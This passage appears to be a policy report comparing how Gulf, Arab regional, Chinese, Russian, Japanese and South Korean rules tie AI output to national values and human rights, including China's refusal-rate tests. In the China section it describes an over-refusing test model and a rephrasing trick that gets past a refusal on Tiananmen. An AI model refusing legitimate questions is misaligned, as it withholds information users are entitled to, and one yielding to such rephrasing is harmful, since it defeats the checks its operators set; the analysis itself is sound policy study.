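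Under another of MOCAI's guidelines, however, AI systems that inform significant decisions should not try to influence people's value judgments without their explicit consent. A chatbot that steered a user away from a care home for an ageing parent because most people nearby would disapprove might follow the community's norms and still break this guideline. The guide covers only significant decisions, but these include small choices that together affect society, such as what a popular website shows its visitors, so it could apply to a widely used chatbot.

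The guide calls for respect for "the rule of law, human rights, society values" without ranking them, but it includes some procedures specifically for rights. Organisations should consider human rights impact assessments where necessary and give people a way to report possible infringements of fundamental rights. They should also document conflicts between principles and explain how they resolved them.

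### Qatar, Oman, Bahrain and Kuwait

The other four Gulf states have also relied on strategies and voluntary principles. In *AI Governance in the GCC States*, Albous, Al-Jayyousi and Stephens (2025) analysed six national AI strategies published between 2018 and 2024, one from each member of the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC). They call the shared approach "soft regulation" and list reconciling AI with cultural values among its common challenges, along with shortages of data and skilled staff. They warn of "ethicswashing", in which governments declare ethical principles but do little to enforce them.

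According to the same study, all six states take part in UNESCO's Recommendation, and none takes part in the Council of Europe's binding AI treaty. Each has therefore at least nominally accepted a voluntary text that puts human rights above local custom.

Qatar's 2019 strategy comes closest to the Saudi clause. It calls for an ethics framework consistent with both Qatari social, cultural and religious norms and international guidelines, and gives neither priority. But Qatar, unlike Saudi Arabia, is a party to the ICCPR, so any rule it based on the clause about what chatbots may answer would have to pass the test in Article 19(3). Kuwait and Bahrain are also parties, but Oman is not. Bahrain has also adopted a voluntary guide to AI ethics agreed by the GCC states.

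### Regional texts, from rights first to religion first

Regional organisations have described more fully than most of these governments the values they want AI to respect, and they disagree about how those values relate to rights.

The Digital Cooperation Organization (DCO), an intergovernmental body based in Riyadh, includes Saudi Arabia, Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman and Qatar among its members. Its *Principles for Ethical AI* (DCO, 2025) emphasises a "human rights-based" approach and places cultural values under fairness and non-discrimination. AI should treat people equitably while respecting cultural diversity, regional differences and local values. The principles also call for protecting and promoting "cultural life and values", so that AI enriches cultures rather than diminishing them. A developer could meet most of this with good Arabic and Urdu, representative data and local examples. The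 text comes closest to letting rights limit values, since it treats culture mainly as something people should be able to enjoy without discrimination.

The DCO's companion report, *Rights by Design* (2025), is less consistent. It describes its guidelines as soft law and tells governments to adapt their policies to local conditions while keeping to internationally accepted human rights standards, which also lets rights limit cultural values. But on freedom of expression, it asks for AI systems that reduce the spread of "harmful and culturally insensitive content", in the same sentence as hate speech and misinformation. Cultural insensitivity is a much lower threshold than hate speech. A sketch of a prophet would meet it, and a clumsy remark about national dress might too. The ICCPR does not list insensitivity as a ground for restricting speech.

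SDAIA and the Islamic World Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (ICESCO) produced the Riyadh Charter on AI for the Islamic World. ICESCO's 53 member states approved it unanimously, according to Riyadh Daily's *SDAIA Supports Saudi Arabia’s Leadership in Shaping Global AI Ethics*. The summary published with ICESCO and SDAIA's *Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World* (2026) presents it as a response to international charters that "do not fully reflect Islamic values". That criticism could also apply to UNESCO's Recommendation, which Saudi Arabia supports. ICESCO praised its members for following international frameworks while using AI for the good of society. As these sources describe it, the Riyadh Charter adds Islamic values to international standards without settling which should prevail.

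The Arab League's educational and cultural organisation, ALECSO, wrote the most demanding clause. Its drafting committee consulted experts from across the Arab world, including officials from SDAIA and the UAE's AI office. ALECSO's *Charter on Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2025) covers education, culture and science. It requires respect for Arab heritage and Islamic beliefs throughout the life of an AI system, and warns developers against "violating Islamic sanctities". It explicitly names generative AI, partly because of a worry, reported in the charter, that developers train such systems on data at odds with Arab culture and values.

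Much of the same charter reads like a human rights document. It calls for respect for human dignity and rights under international law, bars discrimination by religion or political opinion, and sets the goal of making all AI applications in Arab countries consistent with international human rights standards. For the most part, it lists values and rights without ranking them.

In its paragraph on pupils, however, ALECSO lets values limit rights. Developers must take care to keep young people from "any form of cultural, civilizational, religious, or value-based orientation" that conflicts with Arab heritage or Islamic beliefs. A Coptic Christian girl in Egypt might ask the homework chatbot to explain the Trinity, a doctrine that Islam rejects. A sympathetic explanation would expose her to a religious orientation that conflicts with Islamic beliefs, but a refusal would keep her from learning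 about her own faith, even though the Convention on the Rights of the Child protects her freedom of religion. The paragraph has no exception for religious minorities and no requirement to show harm.

Mohamed Ben Amor, who heads the Arab Information and Communication Technologies Organization (AICTO), said at a digital forum in Moscow in October 2026 that AI models must take account of countries' cultural and religious features and respect the values accepted in each, according to *Модели ИИ должны учитывать культурные особенности стран, считает эксперт* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency РИА Новости. He added that Arab states had set up about seven joint committees on AI, which were considering how AI could observe the Arab world's traditional values.

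Ben Amor made these remarks in a speech, and they have no legal force. They also raise the problem of differences between Arab countries, which ALECSO avoided by writing about a single Arab heritage. Tunisia has banned polygamy since 1956, while Saudi Arabia permits it. A model built on his advice would have to describe the practice differently in Tunis and in Riyadh, and an all-Arab standard could not settle which account was right. The agency's report of the speech does not mention rights, so his demand fits none of the four ways of relating values to rights.

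### The speech laws that give the words content

Both SDAIA's guide for executives and the UAE Charter direct developers to local law. The most relevant provisions carry prison terms or fines.

| Provision | What it protects | Maximum penalty or range |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Anti-Cyber Crime Law (2007), Article 6 | Public order, religious values, public morals and privacy | Five years in prison and 3 million riyals |
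| Saudi counter-terrorism law (2017), Article 30 | The king and crown prince, against portrayals that bring religion or justice into disrepute | Five to ten years in prison |
| UAE cybercrime decree-law (2021), Article 25 | The state's reputation, its institutions and founding leaders, the flag, the anthem and other national symbols | Five years in prison and 500,000 dirhams |
| UAE cybercrime decree-law (2021), Article 37 | Islamic sanctities and rites, and other recognised religions | Prison and fines of 250,000 to 1 million dirhams |
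| UAE media penalties (2025) | Religious beliefs | 1 million dirhams |
| UAE media penalties (2025) | The system of government, national symbols and state institutions | 50,000 to 500,000 dirhams |

These provisions give a developer a rough idea of what the softer texts might mean. ALECSO left "Islamic sanctities" undefined, but Emirati criminal law uses the same term for what it protects from insult. If a chatbot in Dubai wrote the sketch of a prophet, a prosecutor could plausibly bring a case under Article 37. The Charter's "social standards" alone would not have settled whether the sketch was allowed.

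The laws are still vague. Saudi Arabia's Article 6 does not define "religious values" or "public morals", and prosecutors and judges have wide discretion over what they cover. In 2023 a Saudi court sentenced Mohammed al-Ghamdi, a retired teacher, to death over posts on X and YouTube activity, relying in part on Article 30. An appeals court later reduced the sentence to 30 years in prison. A developer who studied such cases would probably block far more criticism of the royal family than the law's wording seems to require.

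They also make some of Saudi Arabia's statements on AI hard to take at face value. In December 2024, while hosting the UN's Internet Governance Forum in Riyadh, the Kingdom called for a global agreement to govern AI with humanitarian and democratic values. Computer Weekly's *Saudi Arabia calls for humanitarian AI after tightening screws on rights protesters* reported disbelief among activists campaigning for people imprisoned for decades over criticism on social media.

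Liability for what a chatbot writes is less clear. Article 6 covers people who produce, prepare, transmit or store the forbidden material. A user who asks for the sketch and posts it online is the obvious defendant. The developer's servers also transmit and store the text, but a prosecutor would probably have to show that the company intended or knowingly allowed the offence. Meenagh and colleagues expect the law's penalties to apply to crimes committed using an AI system, which suggests that the user would be the first to face liability.

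The UAE has applied its media rules to AI output. In September 2025 the UAE Media Council announced that using AI to depict national symbols or public figures without official approval breaches the country's media content standards. The council was warning people who publish such images, not penalizing model developers. An image generator could comply by refusing to draw the country's rulers for users in the UAE, and a national edition of ChatGPT would need a similar rule.

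A developer can learn from speech laws which answers are dangerous to give, but not which values should guide the rest. A Saudi family might disagree with a chatbot's answer to the care home question even if the answer insults neither religion nor the king, and speech laws don't help there. SDAIA's Humanity principle also covers that question, but its meaning there is still whatever the developer writes down in the planning phase.

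## China and Russia: official value lists written into rules for AI

China and Russia leave developers less room to decide which values count as national, because each has an official list. The Chinese Communist Party adopted its twelve core socialist values in 2012, and President Vladimir Putin approved seventeen "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values" in 2022. Both governments have since written their lists into binding rules for AI. China's rules cover almost every chatbot open to the public, and a voluntary national standard turns them into tests with pass marks. Russia's law, which Putin signed in July 2026, requires models to be checked against the list only if their developers want official status.

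### The twelve values and Article 4

The Party divides its values into three sets of four. Prosperity, democracy, civility and harmony are goals for the nation. Freedom, equality, justice and the rule of law describe a good society, and patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendliness describe a good citizen. China added the values to its constitution in 2018. Several of these words also appear in Article 2 of the Treaty on European Union, but the Party decides what they mean in China. It uses "democracy", for example, to mean a system under its own leadership in which parties do not compete for power.

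The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services apply the list to AI. They are binding regulations, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued with six other central bodies on 10 July 2023, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023). They took effect that August. Article 4, in the translation in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), obliges people who provide or use generative AI to uphold the core socialist values. The same clause bans several kinds of content:

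- incitement to subvert the state or overthrow the socialist system
- content that endangers national security and interests or harms the nation's image
- incitement to separatism, and content that undermines national unity and social stability
- promotion of terrorism or extremism
- promotion of ethnic hatred or discrimination
- violence and obscenity
- false and harmful information

These are only examples. The ban covers "any content prohibited by laws or administrative regulations", according to a second translation of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

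The CAC's first draft, from April 2023, went further than the final text and required generated content to reflect the core socialist values. Taken literally, that would have required even a noodle recipe to reflect values such as patriotism. The final wording allows such a recipe because it mainly requires providers to keep forbidden content out.

Article 4 also requires providers to prevent discrimination based on ethnicity, faith, sex, age and other traits, and to respect other people's privacy, reputation and health. Article 5 encourages "positive, healthy, and uplifting" content but does not penalize its absence.

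### Registration, security assessment and overseas services

The Interim Measures cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They exempt research and internal use, so a company can give its own staff an unregistered model. Both a developer that sells access to its model and a company that builds a product on that model count as providers. Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* notes that the CAC did not divide duties between the two or make separate rules for developers who release their models' weights.

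China holds a chatbot's provider responsible as the producer of the content, while Saudi law leaves some doubt about whether the developer or the user would answer for a forbidden text. A Chinese provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, correct the model (for instance, through further training) and report it to the authorities. It must also act against users who break the law with its service, and report them.

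Services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must also carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the CAC. The phrase comes from older internet rules, which apply it to forums, chat groups and live streams, and it easily covers public chatbots. The filing system began in March 2022 with rules for recommendation algorithms. According to Asia Society, providers submit the service's form, field and type of algorithm, along with a self-assessment.

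The process for generative AI is closer to licensing. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer by Bit Wise for the newsletter ChinaTalk, reports that developers also submit their rules for labelling training data, blocked keywords and test questions. Officials then get access to the model and run their own tests before its release.

Article 20 covers services run from abroad. If a foreign chatbot breaks the rules, the CAC tells the relevant bodies to take "technical measures and other necessary measures", which in practice means blocking it. China can therefore cut off a foreign company's users in China, but it does not ask the company to change what its model tells users in Canada. The large US developers do not offer their chatbots in mainland China anyway.

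The Interim Measures refer to existing laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law, for penalties. Where those laws have no suitable penalty, regulators can issue warnings, order corrections and suspend the service. The CAC made these duties lighter than it first proposed. According to Asia Society, the draft gave providers three months to retrain a model after forbidden content came to light, but the final text has no such deadline and allows other methods, such as filtering.

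### The national standard and its 31 risks

China's standards authorities issued GB/T 45654-2025 on 25 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November. It describes what counts as a violation of "upholding the core socialist values", which engineers need to know before they can test a model for it. The standard succeeds a technical document of February 2024. The standard's drafters included Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, alongside universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the standard into English as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026).

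The letter T in the standard's number means that it is recommended, so a company breaks no law by ignoring it. But the drafters wrote it to support filing and registration, and a company that cannot show similar results is unlikely to get through that process.

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups.

| Group | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, harm to the national image, obscenity | 50 |
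| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, disclosing trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Privacy, reputation, physical and mental health | 20 |
| Failure to meet the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate or useless medical information | 20 |

The first group repeats the prohibited content in Article 4 almost word for word and ends with anything else the law forbids. None of the twelve values, such as friendliness, honesty or equality, is itself a test item, although the second group covers part of equality. For testing purposes, a model violates the core socialist values when it produces prohibited content.

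This leaves much of ordinary morality unregulated. On the care home question, an answer that starts from the user's finances and one that starts from a child's duties would both pass. A separate clause on accuracy, which has no pass mark, could favour the majority's view of family duty because it asks developers to bring answers closer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception".

Controls begin with the training data. Before collecting from a source, such as a website or a purchased dataset, a developer samples it and must not collect from it if more than 5 per cent of the content contains any of the 29 risks in the first four groups. The developer samples again after collection and drops any source over the same limit, then filters the remaining data with keywords, automated classifiers and manual spot checks.

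An assessor later checks the result for each type of data, such as text or images. In a manual sample of at least 4,000 items, 96 per cent must be free of the risks. In an automated check of at least a tenth of the data, 98 per cent must be. The keyword list must contain at least 10,000 terms and be updated weekly, including at least 200 terms for each risk in the first group and 100 for each kind of discrimination. The other three groups have no keyword minimum.

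Since training data can't vary by country without a separate model, a Chinese developer that follows these steps also removes the material for its users abroad. It is unclear how thoroughly companies follow them. Bit Wise cites an anonymous technology worker in Beijing who thought companies could use non-compliant data and hide it from regulators. Alibaba has publicly asked for looser control of training data in return for stricter control of answers. CSET doubts that officials can enforce the stricter measures while Chinese companies compete so hard and release new models so quickly.

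Tests of the finished model use three sets of questions, which the developer writes and must update monthly. The first set has at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks. The developer draws at least 1,000 for a manual check and at least 1,000 for an automated one, and at least 90 per cent of the answers in each check must be free of every risk. The drafters apply this threshold to the model's direct output, before any further processing, so a company cannot pass by filtering the output of a model that readily writes forbidden text.

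The second set has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, based on the first two groups of risks. The tester samples at least 300 of them, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the sample. The third set has at least 500 questions that the model should not refuse. The tester again samples at least 300, and the model may refuse no more than 5 per cent.

### A worked example

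Suppose a company wants to register a Chinese-language chatbot for the general public and tests three versions with the smallest samples allowed. The results are invented for this example.

| Test | Pass mark | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, manual check of 1,000 | At least 900 | 985 | 940 | 930 |
| Safe answers, automated check of 1,000 | At least 900 | 990 | 950 | 945 |
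| Refusals among 300 questions it must refuse | At least 285 | 297 | 279 | 287 |
| Refusals among 300 questions it must not refuse | At most 15 | 42 | 9 | 13 |
| Result | All four | Fails | Fails | Passes |

Version 1 gives almost no unsafe answers, but it also refuses 14 per cent of the legitimate questions, perhaps because it treats any mention of Tibet as dangerous, even in questions about the region's rivers. The company retrains it to be more forthcoming. Version 2 answers the geography questions, but its refusal rate on questions it should refuse falls to 93 per cent. Version 3 passes after more training on borderline examples. It gives more unsafe answers than either earlier version, but the number is within the first test's limit.

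The pass marks apply to the overall score, so a model could fail every question on one topic and still pass. If a bank of 2,000 questions contains the minimum of 50 on separatism, a random draw of 1,000 will include about 25 of them. A model could answer all 25 unacceptably and still score 97.5 per cent. In the second set, if the bank contains the minimum of 20 questions on separatism, about 12 of the 300 drawn will be on that topic. A model could answer all 12 and still refuse 96 per cent of the 300.

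The tests also don't require anyone to try to trick the model. Bit Wise gives the example of a user who is refused an answer about the Tiananmen protests and then asks for the "false narratives" that foreign media spread about them. A model could pass the question tests and still answer the second request.

Officials' own tests may close some of these gaps. NetEase, a Chinese company that sells compliance services, says provincial offices of the CAC often demand more than the standard does. Bit Wise reports that NetEase advised developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions and show a refusal rate of at least 97 per cent. That advice dates from the 2024 draft, but the final standard has the same minimums as the draft: 2,000 questions and a 95 per cent refusal rate.

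### Why the limit on refusals matters

Without the third set of questions, a chatbot could pass most easily by refusing everything. A refusal contains none of the 31 risks, so the chatbot would score 100 per cent on the first two sets. The third set prevents this by limiting refusals to 5 per cent.

It also applies to the subjects a cautious developer would most want to avoid. The questions must cover China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age, occupation and health, with at least 20 questions on each. The questions for a specialised model, such as one for tax advice, may leave out subjects the model doesn't deal with, but the model must then refuse questions about them.

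This part of the standard does the most to protect users' access to information. A pupil asking about the Qing dynasty or a patient asking about HIV can expect an answer. But the answer also has to pass the first test. The must-answer set may include a question about the Party's record in government, but a reply that harms the national image counts as unsafe, so the developer has to train the model to give an acceptable answer. This encourages soft censorship, in which the model answers but leaves out information.

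The developer also has some discretion over what counts as acceptable. The standard directs it to write its own procedures for deciding whether an answer carries a risk, and does not define "harming the national image" any further. A Saudi company faces a similar task when it has to define Saudi cultural values for itself, but a Chinese company knows that an official will test the model afterwards.

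### Human-like AI and other later rules

China has since extended the values requirement to AI companions. The CAC opened draft measures on human-like AI services for consultation until 25 January 2026, as heise online's *China* reported. It issued the final version with four other bodies on 10 April, and the binding measures took effect on 15 July. The law firm City-Yuwa has published a full Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

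The measures cover services that imitate a person's character and way of speaking to provide continuing emotional interaction, such as a virtual girlfriend or a companion for a lonely pensioner. They exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research. A homework chatbot therefore falls outside them, but it must still comply with the 2023 Interim Measures.

Article 8 bans content that violates the core socialist values. It also bans several things that Article 4 of the Interim Measures does not name, including illegal religious activity, incitement of conflict between groups, and "historical nihilism", the Party's term for accounts of the past that undermine its own. An AI companion playing a grandfather who recalls the famine of 1959 to 1961 could break the ban on historical nihilism even if every detail were accurate.

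Under Article 11, training data must meet the requirements of these values and come from lawful sources. The draft had also asked for data that "reflect excellent traditional Chinese culture", in the translation by the newsletter Geopolitechs. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* described turning this requirement into practical compliance steps as a major challenge. The final version drops that phrase, though Article 6 still encourages companies to use such services to spread culture.

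Much of the rest of the draft protects users from the product. Providers may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors, must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use, and must step in when a user appears suicidal. Xin (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, compares the draft with laws in New York and California and argues that the US laws treat AI as a neutral tool and intervene mainly to prevent extreme harm such as suicide, whereas China builds social values into the design. The contrast is slightly overstated, since a ban on encouraging self-harm also expresses a value, but it describes how Chinese regulators justify controlling what an AI companion says about history or religion.

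Providers must submit a security assessment to the provincial office of the CAC before launch, and again when they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores must check that providers have done so. Fines run from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 if a breach harms someone's life or health. These fines are small for a large company, which would lose far more if ordered to shut the service down. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) says the measures are unlikely to reach providers based abroad because, unlike the 2023 rules, the measures have no express provision on overseas services.

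*AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026) describes two further sets of Chinese rules, a draft on digital virtual humans and the measures on ethics review that ten government departments issued in spring 2026. The measures turn general ethical principles into procedures that officials can check. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that enforcement of AI rules intensified during the year, mainly because of sector-specific rules and new requirements to label AI-generated content.

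### Russia's 2022 decree and 2026 law

Putin approved Russia's list in Decree No. 809 of 9 November 2022, on preserving and strengthening traditional values. The list consists of life, dignity, human rights and freedoms, patriotism, civic-mindedness, service to the Fatherland and responsibility for its fate, high moral ideals, a strong family, creative labour, the priority of the spiritual over the material, humanism, mercy, justice, collectivism, mutual help and mutual respect, historical memory and the continuity of generations, and the unity of Russia's peoples.

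The decree guides state bodies and carries no penalties for companies. It is more specific about threats to the values than about the values themselves. It describes a "destructive ideology" that includes selfishness, permissiveness, denial of Russia's positive contribution to world history, and the promotion of "non-traditional sexual relations". It lists the United States and transnational corporations among the sources of danger.

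Russia's national AI strategy dates from 2019, three years before the list. The first principle in the original text was the protection of human rights and freedoms guaranteed by Russian and international law. At a Moscow conference in November 2023, Putin complained that Western models ignored or cancelled Russian culture, and he approved a revised strategy the following February. Such a strategy sets aims for the government but does not bind developers.

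The binding rule came with Federal Law No. 243-FZ of 26 July 2026. The law covers only large foundation models, the general-purpose models on which developers build other products, according to AEB's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026). Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) reports that a model must have at least one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights, to be covered. The first version would have regulated the whole AI market, according to Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), and Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a presidential council on civil legislation criticised that version. Denuo describes the text that parliament passed as a framework that mainly offers incentives.

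Russia's AI law creates two kinds of official status for models. A "sovereign" model uses only Russian components, while a "national" model may include open components from abroad. Both must conform to Russian legislation and to traditional spiritual and moral values, according to *Путин подписал рамочный закон о регулировании ИИ* (2026) in the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta. Only Russian legal entities can apply, but they can start from a foreign model that anyone may download, provided they control the model's structure and weights. A company that chose DeepSeek-R1 would start with restrictions that a Chinese developer had trained into the weights, and would then have to satisfy Russian officials too.

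According to the bill text quoted in LINUX.ORG.RU's *Госдума России приняла закон* (2026), a model must have "passed confirmation" of its conformity under a procedure that the government will set. The law does not specify who will do the checking, what questions they will ask or what score is enough. It is also unclear whether officials will test the bare model or the product with its filters. Developers need to know this to decide where to make changes.

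Developers still have strong reasons to apply. Only sovereign and national models can claim state support or run on critical infrastructure, according to www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026), which described the June bill. LINUX.ORG.RU adds that only these models get a copyright exception for training and access to data in federal information systems. Where the government starts requiring an approved model, organisations already using another one may keep it until 1 September 2032. Most of the law took effect on 1 September 2026, and the rest follows on 1 March 2027.

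A Russian chatbot without either status does not have to pass the values check, but its developer still has to consider Russia's speech laws, which punish "discrediting" the army and ban positive portrayals of same-sex relationships. Some of these laws now use the decree's vocabulary. Since March 2026, for example, the Ministry of Culture has been able to refuse a distribution certificate to a film that discredits traditional values. Officials could use decisions about films as a model for the AI check.

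### The two lists compared

| | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the list | Communist Party, 2012; constitution since 2018 | Presidential decree, 2022 |
| Content | Twelve values for the nation, society and the citizen | Seventeen values, many about family, history and spiritual life |
| Rule for AI | Interim Measures, 2023 | Federal Law No. 243-FZ, 2026 |
| Who must comply | Providers of generative AI to the public in the mainland | Russian developers who want sovereign or national status |
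| How officials check | Filing, developers' test results and regulators' own tests | A procedure for the government to set |
| Result of failure | No registration, correction orders or suspension | No status, and so no state support or copyright exception |

Patriotism and justice appear on both lists, but the Russian list covers more of private life. A Russian examiner might cite a strong family, the continuity of generations or the priority of the spiritual over the material to object to the care home answer that starts from the user's finances. Another examiner could cite human dignity to approve it. The same answer has none of the risks listed in the Chinese standard.

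China's rules are more precise than Russia's about procedure. They specify how many questions a developer must ask and how many answers may fail, but the developer must still guess what harms the nation's image. In Russia, both the content and the procedure are unsettled. Until the government writes the procedure, Russia's requirement gives a developer little more guidance than the Saudi phrase "cultural values" does.

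China also enforces its rules more strictly. They determine whether a public chatbot may operate, and regulators can review it again after launch. Russia rewards conformity. This incentive could become nearly as strong as China's rules if the government reserves many uses for approved models, because banks, hospitals and ministries would then stop buying unapproved ones.

### Where each government places human rights

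The Interim Measures protect the "lawful rights and interests" of citizens and organisations, meaning rights as Chinese law defines them, and do not use the term "human rights". China's constitution commits the state to respecting human rights and guarantees freedom of speech, but Article 51 forbids citizens to use their freedoms in ways that harm the interests of the state or society, so the official values limit the rights. The national standard tests for discrimination and breaches of privacy, which are also concerns of human rights law, but it treats political speech only as a risk.

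China's non-binding norms for AI are worded differently from its binding rules. A committee under the Ministry of Science and Technology published ethical norms in 2021 that call for respect for human rights and, in the same passage, compliance with national or regional ethics. Like the Saudi principle, the norms don't rank the two. A Chinese developer unsure which to put first would follow the binding rules, which favour the state.

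Russia counts human rights among its traditional values, third on the list after life and dignity. The other entries rank no lower, so collectivism or service to the Fatherland can compete with freedom of expression on equal terms. This differs from the European approach, which defines values as rights. The 2026 law's principles also include respect for traditional values alongside human rights and freedoms, according to Open Systems' *Путин подписал базовый закон о регулировании ИИ* (2026). Only the values have a dedicated check, but rights are covered indirectly because a model must also comply with Russian legislation, and the constitution calls human rights the supreme value.

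The test in Article 19(3) of the ICCPR binds Russia but not mainland China. If it did bind China, the ban on "harming the nation's image" would fail because a country's image is not among the aims the article lists.

If the Russian government required schools or libraries to use only approved models, it would have to justify the limit on what people can ask and learn under this test. If it argued that the limit protects morals, it would face the UN Human Rights Committee's rule against relying on a single tradition. The decree partly addresses this objection by tracing the values to Christianity, Islam, Buddhism, Judaism and other religions, and by describing them as common to believers and non-believers, but it also gives Orthodox Christianity a special role. Article 13 of Russia's constitution is a further difficulty because it forbids the state to make any ideology compulsory.

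## Japan, South Korea and Southeast Asia: dignity, diversity and social harmony

Japanese and South Korean AI texts emphasise human dignity and diversity, and neither country has a list of values like China's or Russia's. Their references to culture mostly mean that a model's answers should show good knowledge of the country. Southeast Asian AI guides are similar, but several governments in the region use other laws to protect racial and religious harmony, the monarchy or the state. Vietnam goes further by including national culture among the principles of a binding AI law.

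### Japan: culture as knowledge of the country

Japan's basic text on AI ethics is the Cabinet Office's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*, a non-binding document from March 2019. Its three values are dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability. Dignity mainly concerns how people relate to machines. People should not depend too heavily on AI, and nobody should use it to control human behaviour for the sake of efficiency. A chatbot that manipulated lonely users into staying online would violate dignity in this sense, but one that told a rude joke about a religion would not obviously do so.

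Japan's Cabinet Office uses "diversity" to mean differences between individuals, and it wants people with different backgrounds, values and ways of thinking to pursue their own well-being. A daughter who wants a care home for her father and a son who thinks the family should look after him are both part of that diversity, so the principle gives a chatbot no reason to favor either view.

The Social Principles rank rights above other aims, stating that the use of AI "must not infringe upon the fundamental human rights" guaranteed by Japan's constitution and international standards. Custom affects a right only in the passage on privacy, which says the balance between using and protecting personal data should reflect society's cultural background and common understanding. That passage might influence how much a medical app tells a patient's relatives, but not what a chatbot may say about religion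 or politics.

Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 is binding, but most of its duties fall on the government. The English text, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization* (2025), does not mention dignity, human rights or culture. It lists crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement as possible harms. Companies must cooperate with government measures, and the government can study cases where AI has infringed citizens' rights and interests, then give guidance. According to Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*, the Act has no penalties, but officials may publish the name of a company that breaches its obligations.

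Article 13 requires the government to write guidelines in line with international norms. The Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters issued the resulting *Guideline for Ensuring the Appropriateness of Research & Development and Utilization* (2025), which is voluntary and also addresses overseas companies. It begins with respect for human dignity and fundamental rights, and with compliance with the law. It deliberately sets no single standard for appropriate AI, partly because the risks and society's tolerance of them may change.

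Japan's closest equivalent to a cultural-values clause is in *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan*, which the cabinet adopted in July 2026. The plan is government policy and does not bind private developers. It directs ministries to promote the development and evaluation of "trustworthy AI based on Japan's culture and customs". The next sentence calls for more high-quality Japanese-language data, and the passage is part of a programme to strengthen domestic models and avoid excessive dependence on any one country or company. The quoted phrase therefore most naturally means that models should be competent in matters specific to Japan. For example, a model asked about a care home should know how Japan's long-term care insurance works and how a family applies for it.

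The plan does not specify what the "evaluation" would measure. Evaluators could check whether a model knows the etiquette of a Buddhist funeral, or mark it down for advising someone to ignore that etiquette. Such a test could carry weight in procurement, since the plan promotes Japanese models for the government's AI service, which already has about 180,000 users.

Japan may soon have penalties for AI companies, but their purpose would be cybersecurity. On 27 November 2026 a government panel outlined a bill to amend the country's AI law. The bill would require providers of advanced AI to take measures against cyberattacks, according to *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026), a Jiji Press report. The report mentions no rule on cultural content.

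### South Korea: a common good left to public debate

South Korea's first national standards, announced in December 2020, gave more attention to the community. They made "humanity" the highest value, as Han reported in *Government Establishes 'AI Ethics Guidelines' Outlining AI Development and Utilization Directions*. Their three principles were human dignity, the public good of society and the purposefulness of technology. The draft's ten requirements included human rights, respect for diversity, publicness and solidarity, according to Asia Economy. Publicness meant using AI for shared benefit, and solidarity meant maintaining relations between different groups and considering future generations. An official could have read solidarity broadly, as a duty not to offend any group, but the standards were soft law and also listed human rights.

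South Korea's AI Basic Act is binding and took effect on 22 January 2026. Its purposes include protecting human rights and dignity, improving the quality of life and strengthening national competitiveness (*Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, CSET translation, 2025). It defines high-impact AI as systems that could significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights in listed fields such as hiring, loans, health care and pupil assessment. A recruitment tool that ranks women below equally qualified men could fall within the definition. The list does not include offence to religion or culture, and the government can add only fields that significantly affect life, physical safety or basic rights.

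The Act also has articles on transparency, safety and risk, and it requires some foreign companies to appoint a representative in the country (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2026). Businesses must label AI output so that users can recognise it, but this requirement does not restrict what the output may contain. The government promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines, and said it would investigate only in exceptional cases such as deaths, human rights violations or national damage, according to Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content*.

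Article 27 of the Act provides for ethics principles, which the government issued in August 2026 as *대한민국 인공지능 윤리원칙* (2026). The document states that the principles have no binding force. The three values are now human dignity, the common good of society and the sustainability of humanity. Neither these values nor the seven principles under them mention national culture or tradition.

South Korea's approach to the common good is far from the Chinese model. The government explains that members of society must judge together what their common interest is, through a debate open to different kinds of people. Korean developers therefore have no list that defines the common good, and neither do officials who want to enforce it.

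The Korean principles state that values can conflict. Like the Saudi principle, they don't rank the values in advance, and they call for the people involved to discuss a balance that suits the situation. But the Korean text also commits the country to human rights under international norms, and South Korea is a party to the ICCPR. The country's constitution allows limits on rights only by statute and only where necessary for national security, public order or public welfare. If parliament restricted speech for the sake of the common good, the restriction would have to pass those tests.

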